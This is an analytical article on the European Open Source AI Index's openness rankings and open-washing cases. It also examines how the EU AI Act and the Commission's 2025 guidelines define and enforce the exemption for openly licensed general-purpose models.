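Liesenfeld and Dingemanse launched the European Open Source AI Index on 24 February 2025. They explained that not everyone enjoyed reading an enormous table, and that many people wanted to compare two models or get advice on what to use in teaching. The new site therefore has filters, a search function, side-by-side comparisons and guides. A small team of academics and community members maintains it at Radboud University, with support from the Dutch Research Council.

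The European Open Source AI Index has 15 features of openness according to its launch post, but 14 dimensions according to another of its pages. The 2024 study also used 14, so that page probably describes the published method rather than the current database.

In April 2025 the team added three performance classes, which the European Open Source AI Index calls Limited, Full and Latest. They are useful because openness grades don't measure how capable a model is. BLOOMZ, for instance, is still near the top although it dates from 2022.

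In the 27 August 2026 version of the index, YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, ranked first. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, was second, followed by BLOOMZ, OLMo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Exact places mean little further down, where twelve consecutive entries, from XVERSE to BitNet, are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that they have the same score.

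Releases from one company can be far apart:

| Developer | Higher-placed release | Lower-placed release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Omnilingual ASR, 16 | Llama 4, 86 |
| OpenAI | Whisper, 20 | GPT OSS, 61 |
| Google | T5, 21 | Gemma, 83 |
| LLM360 | Amber, 7 | Crystal, 111 |

Each grade therefore applies to a release, not a company. Even so, the large companies' best-placed releases are mostly older models, such as T5 from 2019, or specialised tools, such as the speech-to-text models Omnilingual ASR and Whisper. The general-purpose models they promote hardest rank lower. Dingemanse told *Nature* in 2024 that small players had made an extra effort. The top of the list still fits that description, but many small companies are also near the bottom.

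Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, offers an AI assistant called Lumo. In August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index called it "the least open 'open' AI assistant" and accused Proton of setting a new record in open-washing. A year later Lumo was still in last place, and the database listed its base model as "Undisclosed". That alone would lose it many points, because outsiders who don't know which model an assistant runs on can't look up its weights, training data or scientific papers. Lumo's main selling point is privacy, which the index doesn't grade and which doesn't answer the criticism about openness.

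Projects accused of "open-washing" do not always get low grades. According to a May 2025 post from the index, OpenGPT-X, a German project, had fallen short of its own claims with its Teuken models. Yet in August 2026 Teuken ranked 23rd, ahead of every Llama, Gemma and Mistral model. Google's BERT, which another post called the "original sin" of open-washing, ranked 31st. The accusations are consistent with the rankings because a fairly open project can still claim too much. But a reader who sees only the headlines could easily mistake Teuken for one of the worst offenders.

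### Adapting the method to music

In *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca and colleagues (2025) at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona adapted the method to AI systems that generate music. They first asked 110 people in music technology research what an open model should provide. About 79% agreed with the proposed standard for sharing weights, but only 39% agreed with the one for an API. The framework has eight essential categories, graded as open, partial or closed, and five desirable ones, such as a datasheet, which are used only to break ties. Source code, training data and weights count double.

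One author graded each system and two others checked the result. Of the 16 music systems they graded, 11 had a fully open description of how the developers trained them, but only Stable Audio Open had fully open training data. Releasing training data is especially hard in music because rights holders own most recordings and developers often can't republish them.

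## The EU AI Act's exemption for open models, from the 2024 draft to 2026

In their 2024 study, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from a February 2024 draft of the AI Act, the European Union's first general law on artificial intelligence, which was then close to adoption. The draft required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep detailed technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation. It exempted developers who released a model under a "free and open licence" from this requirement, but they still had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office, a new body within the European Commission.

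Liesenfeld and Dingemanse thought the exemption would make the open source label more valuable, because companies that obtained it would avoid work and legal scrutiny. They also expected heavy lobbying over the definition of an open licence and the template. Deciding how much detail was sufficient would "literally become a million dollar question".

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried most that a company could put an OSI-approved licence on its weights, keep everything else secret and still claim the legal benefits. They compared this with fair-trade coffee, which began as a grassroots movement to get farmers and farm workers better terms. Within a decade, Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it and turned it into a marketing tool. Citing research by Daniel Jaffee, they argued that large companies take over such a movement mainly by weakening its standards. The comparison is imperfect, because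 private organisations set fair-trade standards and need companies to take part, while a regulator can define a legal term without companies' consent, although companies can still lobby the regulator.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's remedy was a graded score like the one in their ranking, with a cutoff set by regulators. The same dimensions could supply the headings for the AI Office's template. Lobbyists would then have to win many arguments instead of one. But they could still fight over the weight of each dimension and over the cutoff, which the paper leaves open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse partly conceded the problem when they wrote that their chart of possible metrics was "a manual for lobbyists" as well as a means to counter them.

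### What the law requires

The paper loosely described the public summary as something open developers would have to provide "instead" of technical documentation, but the draft required the summary from every developer. In the early-2024 version reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52c*, open developers were exempt from all the listed duties except providing the summary and having a copyright policy.

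The paper also listed human oversight and conformity assessment (a check that a product meets the legal requirements) among the burdens on general-purpose models. Both belong to the Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems. A company that builds such a system on a general-purpose model may have these duties, but the model's developer does not take them on just by releasing the model.

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The Commission publishes the current text online, one provision at a time. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the main duties for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains which of them an open release removes:

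| Duty | Who receives the information | Does an exempt open model's developer owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Documentation on capabilities, limits and integration | Companies that build on the model | No |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | The authorities | No |
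| A policy for complying with copyright law | Not specified in Article 53 | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

The table shows a further weakness in the paper's argument. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared that open developers would escape scientific scrutiny, but scientists would not have seen the technical documentation anyway, because closed developers give it to the authorities, who must keep it confidential. The exemption mostly keeps documentation from regulators and from companies that build on the model, while the public gets the same summary either way.

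To qualify for the exemption, a developer must, besides licensing the model, publish its parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and how to use it. The developer also must not charge for the model. Under Recital 103, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, a developer can lose the exemption by selling technical support for a component or by using personal data for most purposes other than security. Putting a model in a public repository does not by itself count as making money from it.

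Models with systemic risk cannot qualify for the exemption, whatever their licence. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must meet every obligation in the table. They must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The paper did not discuss the exclusion of these models from the exemption.

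The Act's recitals include the view that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse opposed, as well as part of their own. *Recital 102*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that openly licensed models should count as having "high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights and the information on their architecture and usage are public. The 2024 ranking is strong evidence against this, because developers in its bottom third published weights and little else. Yet the European Commission's *Recital 104* acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the training data, and gives this as the reason for still requiring the summary and the copyright policy.

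Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for AI systems, the finished products that people use. The law firm Orrick calls it "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). The exemption does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems, or systems that interact directly with people, so it does little for chatbot makers.

### The Commission's rules on licences and money

The draft left much to later interpretation. On 18 July 2025, the European Commission gave its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

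The European Commission's guidelines are less lenient about licences than Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had feared. A licence qualifies for the exemption only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or demands further permission once a company passes a certain number of users. Developers may require users to credit them or to share modified versions on the same terms. They may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups.

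A developer also does not qualify for the exemption if it gives the model to academics for free but charges businesses, or if it offers the model only on its own ad-supported website. It may sell optional support or a premium version as long as the free model remains fully usable. Requiring personal data for access counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data only for security.

Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* points out that a licence can qualify for the exemption even if it lets others release modified versions on proprietary terms, as permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0 normally do.

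Many systems in the 2024 ranking were adaptations of other developers' models. Under the guidelines, a developer who adapts a model is normally responsible for a new one only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Few adaptations use that much, so most of these developers do not have to provide documentation or a summary under the rules for general-purpose models, whether their release is open or closed. They also do not have to disclose data that the original developer kept secret.

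### The training summary

Six days after the guidelines, the European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which describes its aim as a "common minimal baseline" for what developers disclose. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107* shows that legislators had already set limits on the summary. The summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and take account of trade secrets.

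A summary of the training data falls well short of the full disclosure that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wanted, since it describes the data without letting readers see it. It could still improve on Meta's vague description of the data for Llama 2. The requirement also covers closed models, and the public often knows even less about their data.

Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office checks whether developers have published a summary of their training data and adopted a copyright policy. It does not compare the summary with the data or assess copyright compliance work by work. An author who suspects that a developer used a particular book may still need other evidence.

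Many groups tried to influence the rules, as the paper had predicted. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template reports more than 430 responses to a consultation in the summer of 2024. Not all the lobbying came from large companies. In EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AIAct*, a joint statement on an earlier draft, commercial and non-profit organisations warned that the proposals would create "impractical barriers" for open developers. The number of responses does not show whose lobbying succeeded, but on licences, at least, the Commission rejected the user limits that Meta had written into its terms.

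### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wrongly calls its model open source in an advertisement may suffer only embarrassment, but it now risks a fine if it fails to prepare the documentation because it relied on an exemption it did not qualify for.

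Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they no longer have some information about their training data, or could retrieve it only with disproportionate effort, they may leave it out of the summary, but they must say so and justify it. Summaries for older models may therefore lack detail about training data, where the 2024 study found the worst gaps.

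The European Commission opened a complaints channel two days before its powers began. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build AI systems on a model can use the channel to report failures such as a missing summary. It is not for researchers or authors who only want to know what is in the training data.

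In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but left the wording of Article 53 unchanged. The regulation affects open developers mainly through a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to do this and systems that foreseeably can and lack adequate safeguards. An open licence gives no exemption from bans, so makers of open image generators need safeguards too. What they must do when users get around those safeguards depends partly on how they released the system, which matters because developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

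### Three models under the legal test

BLOOMZ, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 illustrate how much the legal test differs from the ranking. All three came out before August 2025, so their developers do not yet have to comply, and training each one probably took less computing than the threshold for systemic risk.

| Model | Licence for the weights | Would it qualify for the exemption? | Place in the 2024 ranking |
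|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | RAIL | Probably, but open to dispute | Near the top |
| Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Very likely | In the lower ranks |
| Llama 3 | Meta's own | No | Near the bottom, with 2.5 points out of 14 |

Mistral 7B has the easiest case for the exemption. Apache 2.0 grants all the necessary rights, the weights are public, and Mistral's paid services do not disqualify the model as long as they are optional. The company would only have to ensure that its public information on the model's architecture, capabilities and limits was sufficient. Mistral disclosed nothing about the training data, which earned it a zero in the ranking. This would not disqualify the model, though the company would still have to publish the required summary of that data.

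BLOOMZ is the best documented of the three models, but its legal claim to the exemption is weaker than Mistral 7B's because its RAIL license restricts how it can be used. The Commission's allowance for safety restrictions probably covers these limits, but someone would have to decide whether each one is proportionate.

Llama 3 does not qualify for the exemption because Meta kept the limit on monthly users from Llama 2's licence. The licence's ban on using the model to improve other companies' language models is also a problem because it is unrelated to safety. The consent form might be a problem too if Meta uses the personal data for anything besides security. The law and the ranking give the same result for Llama 3, but for different reasons. Meta could remove these terms and qualify without revealing anything more about its training data.

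The exemption depends on public weights, information on architecture and usage, and the licence, which correspond to at most five of the ranking's 14 dimensions. A developer could therefore qualify with no points for code, training data, instruction-tuning data or any of the six remaining dimensions.

### The case for a licence-based rule

A licence is nonetheless a practical basis for a legal rule, because a developer can read it before releasing a model and usually tell whether the model qualifies. An openness score would depend on graders and on rules that can change, as the ranking's own licence rule did. The authorities would also have to grade every model and hear appeals.

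Low costs also help small developers the most. A university group outside Europe can release a model without hiring a representative or preparing documents for the authorities. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the law's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques".

*Open Source and AI*, by inno3, calls the law's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical way to reproduce a model. The exemption is also badly targeted. OLMo's developers have already published most of what the authorities would ask for, so the exemption saves them little more than the work of reorganizing it. It saves far more work for a developer that has published only weights and basic instructions. The authorities can still demand information from that developer, but they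 have to ask, and they may find that it never wrote the documentation.

The EU could have addressed this without a scoring system by adding a description of the training data to the conditions of its pass-or-fail test, much as the OSI did in its definition. Mistral would then have had to choose between describing its data publicly and documenting it for the AI Office.
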